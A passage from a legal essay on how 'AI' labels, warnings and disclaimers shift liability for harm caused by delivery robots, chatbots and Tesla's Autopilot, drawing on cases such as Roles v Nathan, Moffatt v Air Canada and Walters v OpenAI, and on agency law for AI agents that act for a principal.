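But the label in that case describes the service the shopkeeper is buying. A passer-by has not bought anything from a delivery robot, and a firm that receives the agent's invoices did not choose the cheap bookkeeper. Mrs Hale's pharmacy could not use the argument either. She rang for advice about a prescription, and the business was still a pharmacy even though an AI answered the phone.

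### The bridge with a sign on it

A warning can still count in a deployer's favour if it removes the danger. English law takes this approach with occupiers, the people who control land or buildings. Under section 2(4)(a) of the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, if a visitor is harmed by a danger the occupier warned them about, the warning protects the occupier only if it was "enough to enable the visitor to be reasonably safe".

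In 1951 the House of Lords held that an occupier was not liable to a visitor who fully understood the danger, even if the visitor had no real choice about facing it. Parliament later changed the law, and in *Roles v Nathan* (1963) Lord Denning explained the new rule with the example of a rotten footbridge over a stream. If the bridge is the only way in or out, a sign saying that it is dangerous does not protect the occupier, because visitors have to cross anyway, but the occupier has done enough if the sign tells visitors to use a safe bridge a hundred yards away.

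The case concerned two chimney sweeps who died from fumes while working on a boiler's flue with the fire alight. An expert had warned them of the danger. The court held that the occupier was not liable. One judge said that the sweeps "knew as much about the danger" as the occupier's agent did, and that they were free to put the fire out first. Like a visitor with a choice of two bridges, they could have avoided the danger.

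A robot's "Keep clear" sign works the same way. On a wide pavement, people can follow the sign and pass the robot safely. On a narrow one, with a wall on one side and traffic on the other, a woman with a pushchair cannot keep clear without stepping into the road. The sign should give the operator no protection in that case, because she cannot safely follow it.

The 1957 Act does not apply directly to most delivery robots, because their operators do not control the pavement. *Billings (AC) and Sons Ltd v Riden*, a House of Lords decision from the same year, is relevant because it concerned building contractors who did not occupy the house where a visitor was hurt. The court held that a person who knows of a danger and faces it anyway can still recover, unless the danger was one that "no sensible man would have incurred". Sensible people walk past delivery robots every day, so a pedestrian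 whom a label had warned could probably still recover.

The warning also has to be where people will see it. In *Woollins v. British Celanese Ltd* (Denning, Danckwerts and Salmon, 1967), an electrical engineer fell from hardboard roofing, and a warning notice in the wrong place did not protect the occupier. An AI label on the front of a robot is also in the wrong place if the robot injures people by reversing into them.

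Deka Chambers' *No duty to warn of the obvious* (2016) describes a man who fell over the low side of a small humped footbridge in a London park while pushing a bicycle, and suffered a serious spinal injury. The Court of Appeal held that the council had no duty to warn people of a danger they could see. An operator could fairly say that a six-wheeled robot doesn't need the word "robot" on it for the same reason. But a passer-by can't see a gap in the robot's sensors, so this rule does not excuse an operator who keeps quiet about it.

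### Notices that exclude liability

An operator might post a notice that it accepts no liability instead of giving a warning. Such notices used to be fairly effective in England. In 1972 the Court of Appeal rejected a claim over an accident at a jalopy race because notices at the track had excluded the organisers' liability.

Parliament largely stopped this with the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. A business cannot use a contract or a notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. It can exclude liability for other losses, such as a broken phone, only if the term or notice is reasonable. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 now sets similar rules for notices addressed to consumers, but the test for other losses is fairness.

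Both Acts also provide that being aware of a notice that excludes liability does not in itself show that someone accepted the risk. In Britain, a sticker reading "Autonomous robot. Pass at your own risk" would therefore do little to protect the operator from liability if the operator's negligence caused the robot to break someone's leg.

The 1977 Act still applies if a notice denies the duty of care instead of the liability. In a 1989 case, the House of Lords applied the Act to a surveyor's disclaimer of responsibility to a house buyer, and found the disclaimer unreasonable. The buyer had relied on the surveyor's valuation, and the surveyor knew that she would. A buyer who relied on an AI valuer could make a similar argument if the report ended with "AI can make mistakes".

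These statutes do not restrict genuine warnings. A warning such as "Reversing. Keep clear" does not exclude liability, but it may help to show that the operator took reasonable care. Operators therefore benefit from giving people information they can act on, at least when the warning works.

American law is less uniform, and courts in many states enforce signed waivers. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third), however, the seller of a new product cannot use a disclaimer to defeat an otherwise valid claim for personal injury.

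### Why a sign does not replace a sensor

The same Restatement separates a product's warnings from its design. According to Marchant and Lindor, a product has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence leaves the product not reasonably safe. It has a design defect if the same is true of a reasonable alternative design. Marchant and Lindor expect makers of self-driving vehicles to meet the duty to warn fairly easily in most cases, and consider design the more important issue.

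A good label can defeat a claim about missing warnings. Stein cites a federal court in Ohio that dismissed one such claim partly because the injured man had understood the warning on a saw blade. But he would need a different argument to win a claim that the saw should have had a guard.

Comment l to section 2 of the Restatement addresses that complaint. A manufacturer that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so instead of using a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. Under the comment, warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design", because they may not reach everybody, and people who do read them may be inattentive or have too little motive to follow them.

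The Restatement illustrates this with a refuse truck. The back carries a warning, in large red letters, to keep hands and feet away from the compactor. A worker jumps onto the rear step as the truck moves off, loses his balance, and the machinery severs his foot. He can still claim that the truck needed a guard, because no warning could have stopped him from slipping.

In 1998 the Supreme Court of Texas applied the comment to a case in which a tyre exploded after a mechanic put it on the wrong wheel. The tyre was 16 inches and the wheel 16.5. A prominent label on the tyre warned against this mismatch and showed a worker being thrown into the air. The court upheld the damages award against the manufacturer because the jury could find that a stronger design would have prevented the explosion.

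In a hypothetical example, a company runs 1,000 delivery robots that cannot detect people behind them. Without any precaution, they would reverse into ten people a year, with an average loss of $20,000 each. A sign on the back would prevent two of these accidents, while a rear sensor costing $60 per robot would prevent nine.

- With the sign alone, eight people get hurt, and their losses come to $160,000 a year.
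- With the sensor alone, one person gets hurt, and the loss is $20,000 a year.
- The sensors cost $60,000 in total and avoid a further $140,000 of losses in the first year.

On these figures, the sign does some good, but a robot without the sensor probably has a defective design. If the sensor cost $2,000 per robot, fitting the fleet would cost $2 million, and the company would have a much better case for relying on a sign instead. Even then, it could make the robots reverse more slowly.

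The sensor also protects people a sign cannot help, such as a toddler, a blind man or someone facing the other way. Industrial robots have long had such protections. Marchant and Lindor mention a robotic shuttle for moving wool, with pressure-sensitive mats that stopped it when anyone stepped on them. The shuttle killed a worker after its operator disabled the mats.

An intention signal can even add to the care an operator owes. It encourages pedestrians to rely on it, as some did in the track experiments, so the operator has a duty to keep it accurate that the operator of an unmarked van would not have.

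### Sharing the loss

None of this stops a label from costing the injured person money. Under comparative fault, the court first decides that the deployer was negligent or its product defective. The deployer then tries to prove that she also failed to take reasonable care of herself, and that this contributed to her injury. If it succeeds, the jury, or a judge sitting alone, gives her a percentage of the fault and reduces her damages accordingly:

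award = total damages × (1 − her share of the fault).

The High Court of Australia thought a claimant's knowledge should be considered here. What Imbree knew about McNeilly did not change the care McNeilly owed him, but it did affect what Imbree should have done for his own safety. Imbree saw the tyre but did not tell the boy to drive straight over it, and he had not given him the basic advice to do nothing sudden on a dirt road. The court put Imbree's share of the responsibility at 30%. The New South Wales Court of Appeal, applying the lower standard from *Cook*, had put it at two-thirds.

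Imbree's damages came to about A$9.56 million before any reduction. A 30% reduction would take about A$2.87 million, and a two-thirds reduction about A$6.38 million. The lower standard had hurt him even though he won, because judges who expected less of McNeilly blamed Imbree for more of the accident. A label that lowered the care owed by a robot's operator would probably also reduce the damages of people who could still prove negligence.

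Instructors and supervisors are poor models for passers-by because they have some influence over the driving. A closer match is the electrician in *Budris v. Robotic Resources*, who refused to move his ladder away from a robot under repair. Stein reports that the jury put his share of the loss at 2%, or $70,000 of $3.5 million. People at the scene had told him about that particular robot and exactly what to do, and he had time to do it. Since even that specific warning shifted only 2% of the loss to him, a sticker reading "AI" should shift almost none to a passer-by.

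But *Budris* is a single verdict, and another jury could have chosen 20%. Judges disagree just as widely. In 2004, a car hit a thirteen-year-old Scottish girl who had got off a school minibus. The trial judge held her 90% responsible. An appeal court reduced this to 70%, and the UK Supreme Court reduced it to 50%, with two of its five judges dissenting.

English courts also consider how much harm each side could do. spiked's *blind spot* (2003) criticises a Court of Appeal decision about a driver who hit a woman walking in the road. The driver failed to see her until the last moment, and she had ignored at least two warnings from passing drivers. The court still found the driver more to blame, and Lady Justice Hale observed that a car can usually do far more damage to a person than a person can to a car. The article objects that courts should judge what people did, not what they might have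 done.

The objection has some force, because a heavy vehicle doesn't make its driver careless. But anyone in charge of something that can kill has to watch where it is going, and the woman was a danger mainly to herself. This reasoning would help pedestrians more against driverless taxis than against a delivery robot at walking pace, which is unlikely to kill an adult.

### A delivery robot and $100,000 of damages

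Suppose a delivery robot without a rear sensor finds a kerb ramp blocked, reverses, and knocks down a woman standing behind it, breaking her hip. A jury finds the operator negligent and puts her losses at $100,000. The table gives three versions of what happened, with percentages that a jury might plausibly choose.

| Label on the robot | What she did | Her share | Her award |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI delivery robot", on its side | Waited at the crossing with her back to it | 0% | $100,000 |
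| "Cannot detect people behind it. Keep clear", on its back | Read the sign, then stood close behind it looking at her phone | 10% | $90,000 |
| The same sign, and a beeper that sounds before it reverses | Read the sign, heard the beeper, had room to move and stayed to finish filming | 30% | $70,000 |

In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, the second and third women would probably get nothing. With some exceptions, those states still bar a negligence claim if any fault by the injured person contributed to the accident. A sign that reduces a woman's damages by $10,000 in California could eliminate the full $100,000 in Virginia.

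Her share of the fault depends on several facts about the label, most importantly whether it described the danger that hurt her and told her how to avoid it. "AI delivery robot" does neither, so she was not careless to ignore it.

She must also have had time to act on the sign. Suppose she can read it from three metres and the robot reverses at one metre per second. She has three seconds before the robot reaches her. Reading the seven words takes nearly two of them, which leaves her about one second to understand the danger and get out of the way. If she had been standing behind the parked robot for a minute, the operator's case would be much stronger.

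Her share should also depend on whether obeying the sign would have helped. As a rule of thumb, English courts reduce damages for passengers who weren't wearing seat belts by 25% if a belt would have prevented the injury, by 15% if it would have made the injury less serious, and not at all if it would have made no difference. By the same logic, if the robot swerved as it reversed and would have hit her even at a sensible distance, the sign should not reduce her damages.

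The injured person's eyesight, age and language would also matter. A jury should not reduce a blind woman's damages because she failed to read a sign. A beeper would alert her, but not someone who is deaf. A jury also should not expect a six-year-old to work out what "cannot detect" means for someone standing nearby.

The sign can also increase the operator's share, because it is evidence that the company knew about the blind spot. If a sensor would have cost $60 and the company had already received complaints about reversing robots, a jury might assign the woman with the phone 2% of the fault instead of 10%, as in *Budris*. She would then receive $98,000.

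Most claims never reach a jury. The High Court of Australia thought that few if any courts had used *Cook* to deny liability, but it assumed that the decision had affected settlement terms. An insurer could likewise use a label to negotiate lower settlements. If 50 people a year have claims like this one and settle for 10% less on average because of the sign, the operator saves $500,000 a year, even if the sign prevents no injuries.

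## Disclosures that protect the discloser and not the person told

Blame laundering means using a disclosure to shift blame to people who could not use it to protect themselves, while taking no more care than before, or less. An operator may be doing this if a sign saves it $500,000 a year but prevents no injuries. The blame usually costs those people money, as when an injured woman accepts a lower settlement.

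Blame laundering does not require a dishonest motive. A company may put "AI" stickers on its robots only because the law requires it. The laundering starts when the company's insurer tells a man with a broken ankle that the sticker should have made him more careful. Other uses of notices can look similar, so the table shows how they differ.

| Use of a notice | Example | What happens to the blame |
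|---|---|---|
| Fair warning | "Cannot detect people behind it. Keep clear", on a robot with plenty of room around it | Some may fairly move to a person who reads the sign and stays close |
| Honest allocation of risk | A shopkeeper accepts a cap on what a bookkeeping agent's maker will pay him, in return for a lower price | It moves to someone who knew the terms, could refuse them and got something in exchange |
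| Useless notice | An "AI" sticker that the operator never mentions when someone makes a claim | It stays where it was |
| Blame laundering | The operator's insurer cites the same sticker against a woman whom the robot reversed into | It moves to someone whom the sticker could not have helped |

A notice that is fair to one person can be unfair when used against another. The shopkeeper's liability cap is fair to him, but his customers never agreed to it. If the agent sends one of them a false demand for payment and its maker cites the cap against her, the maker is using it to avoid blame.

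Three questions help to identify blame laundering:

- Did the notice reach the injured person in time?
- Could she have used it to avoid the harm at a reasonable cost?
- Did the discloser take less care because of the notice?

If the notice never reached the affected person, or she could do nothing with it, the discloser has no good reason to count the notice against her. It is harder to find out whether the discloser also took less care, because that depends on what it would have done without the notice. A memo cancelling a planned sensor once the lawyers had approved a sign would be strong evidence that it did, and a rival's decision to fix the same fault would be weaker evidence.

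### How a notice can make the discloser less careful

A company may take less care simply because the notice saves it money. Fitting rear sensors to the fleet of 1,000 delivery robots would cost $60,000 and cut the losses from reversing accidents from $160,000 a year to $20,000. If the sensors last a year, a company that pays for every injury saves $80,000 overall by fitting them.

Now suppose the company can use the signs on its robots to shift 60% of each loss to the people it injures. It pays $64,000 a year without the sensors and $8,000 with them. The sensors now save it only $56,000, less than they cost, so a company that considers only its own finances leaves them off, and seven more people a year get hurt. In Virginia, where any fault by the injured person usually ends her claim, the company would get the same result by proving such fault in six cases out of ten.

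People may also become less scrupulous after a disclosure without calculating anything. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 paper by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, reports the best-known evidence. In their experiment, participants guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw briefly and from a distance. Each got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jars up close. Some advisers earned more when the participant's guess was accurate, and others when it was high. In some pairs, the participant knew that the adviser profited from high guesses.

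Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who profited from high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser did not know about this conflict of interest, and about $24 when the guesser did. Guessers who knew went about $6 below the advice, instead of about $3, to allow for the bias. But the advice was $4 higher, so they still guessed about a dollar more than those who did not know, and disclosure left them worse off while benefiting the advisers.

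Cain and his colleagues proposed two explanations. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to make up for it. An adviser may also feel that a listener who knows about the conflict has had fair warning, which makes biased advice seem more acceptable. In 2011 the same researchers found a similar increase in bias when people advised others on house prices.

Other experiments have had different results. Ismayilov and Potters published theirs in 2013 as *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. When advisers had to disclose conflicts, more of them avoided having one, and their advice improved. They apparently liked being able to say they had nothing to disclose.

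The difference between these results matters for AI labels. A company that has to announce its robots' blind spot has a reason to fix it, because it can take the sign down once it fits a sensor. A label saying "This is an AI" gives the company no such reason, because no repair will entitle it to remove the label, but its staff may still feel that they have given people fair warning. This is an inference from experiments in which individuals gave advice for money, and companies deciding what to spend on safety may behave differently.

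### Warnings to a reader about someone else

*Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025, shows that a warning to one person can defeat another's claim. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. ChatGPT wrongly replied that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters said in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* that ChatGPT had described a nonexistent lawsuit against him.

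The judge dismissed his defamation claim before trial for three independent reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. One was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact. The answers contained contradictions and other red flags, and the judge said ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it sometimes gets facts wrong (MLex, *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed*, 2025).

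Walters would have lost even without the warnings. As a public figure, he had to prove actual malice, meaning OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025) reports that he could not. The judge also found that he had no damages to recover.

The warnings never reached Walters as the person at risk, and he could have done nothing with them. But a warning to the reader can do more than launder blame in a defamation case, because defamation, unlike a broken leg, harms someone through what other people believe about him. If the warning stops the reader from believing a falsehood, it protects the person the falsehood is about. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025), Walters failed to show that the journalist believed the output.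 The conversation does not seem to have damaged his reputation, whether because of the warnings or the contradictions.

The same reasoning would be much harder on someone if the reader believed a false answer about them. Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant, reads a made-up claim that she was convicted of theft, and rejects her. She sees neither the answer nor the warning under it that AI can make mistakes. The employer sees the warning, but it appears under every answer, so it gives the employer no particular reason to doubt this one.

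If the chatbot's maker relied on that line to defeat her claim, it would be using disclosure to escape blame. *Walters* does not require that result, because the judge was considering one journalist who had several reasons for doubt, while the employer may have had none. But a court that let a standing disclaimer defeat a claim by itself would protect the maker against the people least able to correct the chatbot's mistakes.

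### Air Canada and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline pointed to a notice that had reached the person who lost money. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after his grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot told him, wrongly, that he could apply for the bereavement discount after travelling, and the airline refused when he did. Business Law Today reports that the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the chatbot had also given him a link to the page on bereavement travel.

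Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website, and that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal took the second argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal person responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024) quotes the passage in which the tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

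Moffatt could have clicked on the link, but nothing suggested that the page would contradict the answer he had just received. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. A chatbot would also be of little use to a customer who had to check every answer.

The airline could have checked the chatbot's answers against the rule much more easily than a customer could, because it had written the rule and ran the chatbot. One correction would have protected every later customer, but the airline noted the problem, so that it could update the chatbot, only after Moffatt complained.

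An AI label would not have helped Moffatt work out which answer to doubt. Air Canada would have had a better defence if it had warned that the chatbot could be wrong about refunds and asked customers to check the linked page before paying. The decision has limited weight because such rulings do not bind the courts, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it low-level and its analysis rather superficial.

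### The crash on Card Sound Road

Moffatt and the journalist used the systems that misinformed them, but Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo had no dealings with the Tesla that hit the car beside them in Florida on 25 April 2019.

Its owner, George McGee, was using Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed but needs a driver to watch the road. He had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62 mph when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Benavides Leon and Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

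The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what Tesla had told McGee. The owner's manual, which he could open on the car's touchscreen, warned against using automatic steering where pedestrians might be present and said that ignoring the instructions could cause death. Each time McGee switched the steering on, a message told him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over.

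About 66 seconds before the crash, he received another message that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. The car later detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but made no sound. A visual alert that Autopilot had shut down appeared 1.65 seconds before impact. At 62 mph, the car covers about 46 metres in that time, which is too short a distance for a driver to react and stop.

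None of these messages reached the two people standing by the Tahoe. Warnings inside a car can protect people outside it only if the driver acts on them. A turquoise lamp on the bonnet would not have helped either, since the two could not have known that the car would leave the road where they stood.

There is also evidence that Tesla relied on a warning where it could have used a restriction. Tesla told drivers in the manual to use automatic steering only on highways and similar roads, but McGee was still able to use it on a two-lane county road. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo argued that Cadillac's Super Cruise already could not be used outside the roads it was meant for. US accident investigators had recommended in 2017 that carmakers build in such limits.

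Tesla's records showed that McGee had repeatedly ignored its messages. In the three months he had owned the car, it had locked him out of automatic steering 23 times for not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and kept using it. Tesla didn't give him more training or significantly restrict his use of the system.

This does not prove that Tesla would have been more careful without the warnings. Tesla argued that industry guidance at the time left drivers to decide when to use such features, and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. But the company knew that this driver was not responding to its messages, and it kept relying on those messages to protect the people around him.

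### Whose failure to read?

Tesla asked the court to throw out the claim that its warnings were inadequate, arguing that everybody knows it is dangerous to drive without looking at the road. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that this might not be obvious. Tesla's own surveys had found that many consumers thought the name "Autopilot" meant the car could drive itself. McGee admitted that he was responsible for driving safely, but he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

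The court held that the on-screen messages were closer to instructions than warnings, because they did not mention what could happen if a driver ignored them. The manual did, and its wording appeared clear. McGee had never read it, which would normally defeat the claim under Florida law. But a jury could find that the manual was so hard to reach on the touchscreen that Tesla was to blame for his not reading it.

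After losing at trial, Tesla argued in its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) that because McGee did not read the manual's warnings, no flaw in them could have caused the injuries. This causation argument has some force, since better wording in an unread manual would have saved nobody. But it also means the manual did nothing to protect Benavides Leon and Angulo, so Tesla can hardly count it as part of the care it took for them.

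The court did dismiss a claim that Tesla had negligently misled people about what Autopilot could do. Under Florida law, only someone who relied on a false statement can bring that claim, and the two people by the Tahoe had not relied on anything Tesla said. Bystanders therefore cannot sue for misrepresentation over a company's boasts to its customers, yet the company can use its warnings to those customers to reduce what it pays the bystanders.

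The verdict shows how large that reduction can be. In August 2025 the jury put the compensatory damages at $129 million and held Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67% (Reuters, 2025). McGee had already settled and was not a defendant, and Tesla did not have to pay his share. Tesla therefore owed about $42.6 million of the compensation. The claimants could not collect the remaining $86 million or so from Tesla, though they had whatever McGee had paid them to settle. Each percentage point of fault that moved from Tesla to McGee reduced the compensation Tesla owed by $1.29 million.

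The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which more than made up the difference. Most injured people get no such award. In an ordinary case, a company can save a lot by blaming a driver with little money, even if nobody suggests the pedestrian was at fault.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending that summer. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment.

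Business groups have asked for the same in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that it is "nonsensical" to hold manufacturers liable for not warning of obvious risks, and that verdicts like this one will deter companies from adding safety features. Their case is helped by McGee's admissions that he knew he had to watch the road and that the car would not stop at stop signs.

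Their brief also cites a news article on why warning labels may be pointless. If drivers do ignore labels, that strengthens the case for building protection into the car, as the claimants said Tesla should have done. The brief argues in response that extra features have dangers of their own. A car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may also brake for things that are not there and be hit from behind. Automatic braking does carry that risk, but preventing drivers from switching on Autopilot where the manual tells them not to use it would not cause phantom braking.

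### The person nearest the machine

People in McGee's position can become what Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a moral crumple zone. A human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

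After Uber's fatal self-driving crash in Arizona in 2018, for example, prosecutors decided not to charge the company but did charge the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The charge had some basis, because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had designed her job, which was mostly watching a car drive itself, and had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own system was in control.

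Robertson's *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (2024) examines how carmakers deflect liability in this way. They sell systems that do much of the driving, tell owners to supervise constantly, and hold them fully responsible if supervision fails. Robertson thinks this position is probably wrong under current American law, because product liability and comparative fault let courts divide the loss between driver and manufacturer.

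She also considers it unfair. A driver who has little to do comes to rely on the system too much and reacts more slowly when they need to intervene. Manufacturers can make this worse by exaggerating what their cars can do, a practice known as "autonowashing". In a 2016 video, Tesla told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw it, but a company that advertises its cars this way weakens its own warnings, and then benefits from those warnings in court if a driver believes the advertisement.

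People tend to blame whoever was at the controls, so an operator can end up in a moral crumple zone without any disclosure. Blame laundering depends on a notice, but it can shift blame onto a passer-by who never touched the machine. McGee only partly fits Elish's description, because he could have avoided the crash by looking up and a large share of the fault was his. The objection is to Tesla's claim that he deserved all the blame.

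Juries may be less willing to accept that claim when the person hurt was not driving. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury found Tesla blameless. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes were drivers, according to the school's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), so juries seldom hear a case like Benavides Leon's.

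Experiments suggest that observers tend to blame the human more than the machine. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues had participants read about crashes in cars that a person and a machine controlled together. The Benavides jury's split of 67% to 33% fits this pattern, although a single verdict is weak evidence.

Those studies compared a driver with a machine, so they do not show whether an AI label would make observers blame a pedestrian. A direct test would describe the same accident to mock jurors, with and without a label on the robot, and ask each juror to divide the fault. If the injured woman's share rose even though the label told her nothing she could use, the label would be shifting blame to her through the jurors' intuitions, before any lawyer had argued the point.

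### Blaming the machine in California

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants in lawsuits over harm from an AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would fail under this rule. Utah has a similar ban, but only for its consumer-protection laws.

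Under AB 316, the injured person still has to prove her case, for example by showing that the company was negligent. The company can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or point to the fault of other people.

A developer might argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what its agent did. That is a legitimate defence to negligence, but it can come close to saying that the AI acted on its own, which the law forbids as a defence. Courts will have to decide whether the developer is describing the limits of reasonable testing or only rephrasing the forbidden defence.

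A defendant's freedom to blame other people matters more for disclosure. Suppose a delivery robot in Sacramento reverses into a woman waiting at a crossing with her back to the robot. Its operator cannot argue that the robot decided to reverse by itself, but can still argue that the robot had an "AI" sticker and that she should have kept an eye on it. AB 316 allows a court to reject that argument but does not require it to.

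A legislature could close this gap by letting a notice reduce an injured person's damages only if the deployer proves that it reached her in time and contained information she could use. The operator in Sacramento then could not use its sticker to reduce damages. It could still rely on a specific warning if the injured person had read it and had room to keep clear.

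## Naming who is behind the agent

An "AI" sticker would not help the woman in Sacramento protect herself, but the robot owner's name and telephone number would tell her whom to claim from. Since those details don't warn of any danger, the owner could hardly argue that she had read them and accepted a risk. Disclosing the principal is mostly useful after something has gone wrong, and it usually makes things harder for whoever discloses.

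People have done business through human agents for centuries, and the law already has rules for when an agent does not disclose whom he works for.

### One booking, three kinds of principal

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control, according to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Under sections 6.01 to 6.03, who is a party to a contract that an agent makes depends on what the other side knew.

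Suppose Ms Okafor asks Daniel, a human assistant, to book a restaurant's private room for forty people, with a minimum charge of $3,000. Nobody turns up, and the restaurant wants to be paid.

- **Disclosed principal (6.01).** Daniel said, "I am booking for Ms Okafor." The contract is between her and the restaurant. Daniel is not a party unless he and the restaurant agreed that he would be, so the restaurant has to claim from her.
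- **Unidentified principal (6.02).** Daniel said he was booking for a client but not which one. Ms Okafor is a party to the contract and, unless he and the restaurant agreed otherwise, so is Daniel.
- **Undisclosed principal (6.03).** Daniel booked in his own name and mentioned nobody else. He is a party because the restaurant thought it was dealing with him. Ms Okafor is a party too, unless the contract excludes her.

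If Daniel did not name her, the restaurant can pursue either of them until it has received $3,000 in total. Daniel can avoid liability by naming her, so the rule encourages him to do so. If he refuses, the restaurant at least has a claim against him.

The law doesn't forbid agents from keeping their principals secret, because some principals have good reasons for secrecy. A textbook from LBCC, an American college, gives the example of an estate agent in Aspen whose famous clients don't want photographers to know where they are buying. In the 1960s, Disney bought land for its Florida park through companies with other names, and nearby prices jumped once newspapers worked out who the buyer was.

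Rasmusen (2004) gives an economic reason for holding undisclosed principals to their agents' contracts: the law should put a loss on whoever could have avoided it most easily. Ms Okafor chose and instructed Daniel, so she was better placed than the restaurant to prevent a booking she didn't want.

However, under section 6.11, the restaurant could cancel the contract if Daniel had falsely denied acting for anyone and he or Ms Okafor had known that the restaurant would refuse to deal with her.

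### When the agent is a program

Suppose Ms Okafor uses an AI calling agent instead of Daniel. Kleinberger (2011) explains in a textbook on agency that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, even if it acts as a go-between. The Restatement treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. Ms Okafor is therefore still responsible for the booking, much as if she had filled in a form on the restaurant's website, but the restaurant can no longer claim from Daniel.

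| What the restaurant hears | Whom it can claim from if Daniel calls | Whom it can claim from if an AI agent calls |
|---|---|---|
| "I am calling for Ms Okafor" | Ms Okafor | Ms Okafor |
| "I am calling for a client" | Ms Okafor or Daniel | Ms Okafor, if it can find her |
| No mention of a client | Ms Okafor or Daniel | Ms Okafor, if it can find her |

If Daniel does not name his client, he may have to pay $3,000 himself. An AI agent has no money, and the company that provides it has not agreed to pay for a room, though it might be liable on another ground, such as negligence. The restaurant therefore needs the client's name more when the caller is an AI.

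The restaurant also has less reason to believe the name when a program gives it. If Daniel claims to act for Ms Okafor without her permission, he is generally liable to the restaurant for the loss this causes. The restaurant cannot recover anything from a program that gives the wrong name, so the name is of little use until someone has checked it, perhaps by ringing Ms Okafor back.

### What the European Commission asks for

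In paragraph 31 of its guidelines, the European Commission applies Article 50(1) to agents that can interact with people while carrying out tasks, such as making bookings, handling correspondence, negotiating contracts or buying things. Providers must design these agents to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Commission reasons that people should know where a message comes from and who delegated the authority to send it, and that someone should be accountable for the consequences.

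The rest of the paragraph contains the rules, described earlier, on chains of agents, unforeseen encounters and reminders to the agent's own user.

The Act itself only weakly supports the demand for a name, because Article 50(1) does not mention a principal. When the European Commission sets out what the notice must contain, it lists only the other party's "artificial, non-human nature". Even in paragraph 31, an agent that might meet people unexpectedly has to disclose itself "as such", which seems to mean as an AI.

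In an analysis of the May draft (Conventus Law, 2026), the law firm Bird & Bird points out that the Act never uses the word "agent", and that the Commission considered adding rules on agents to a package of amendments but decided against it. In the firm's view, the Commission was using guidelines to settle a question that the legislation had left open. That criticism was about the rule on unforeseen encounters, but it applies more strongly to the demand for a name. The firm also expects national authorities to follow the guidelines closely even though they are not binding.

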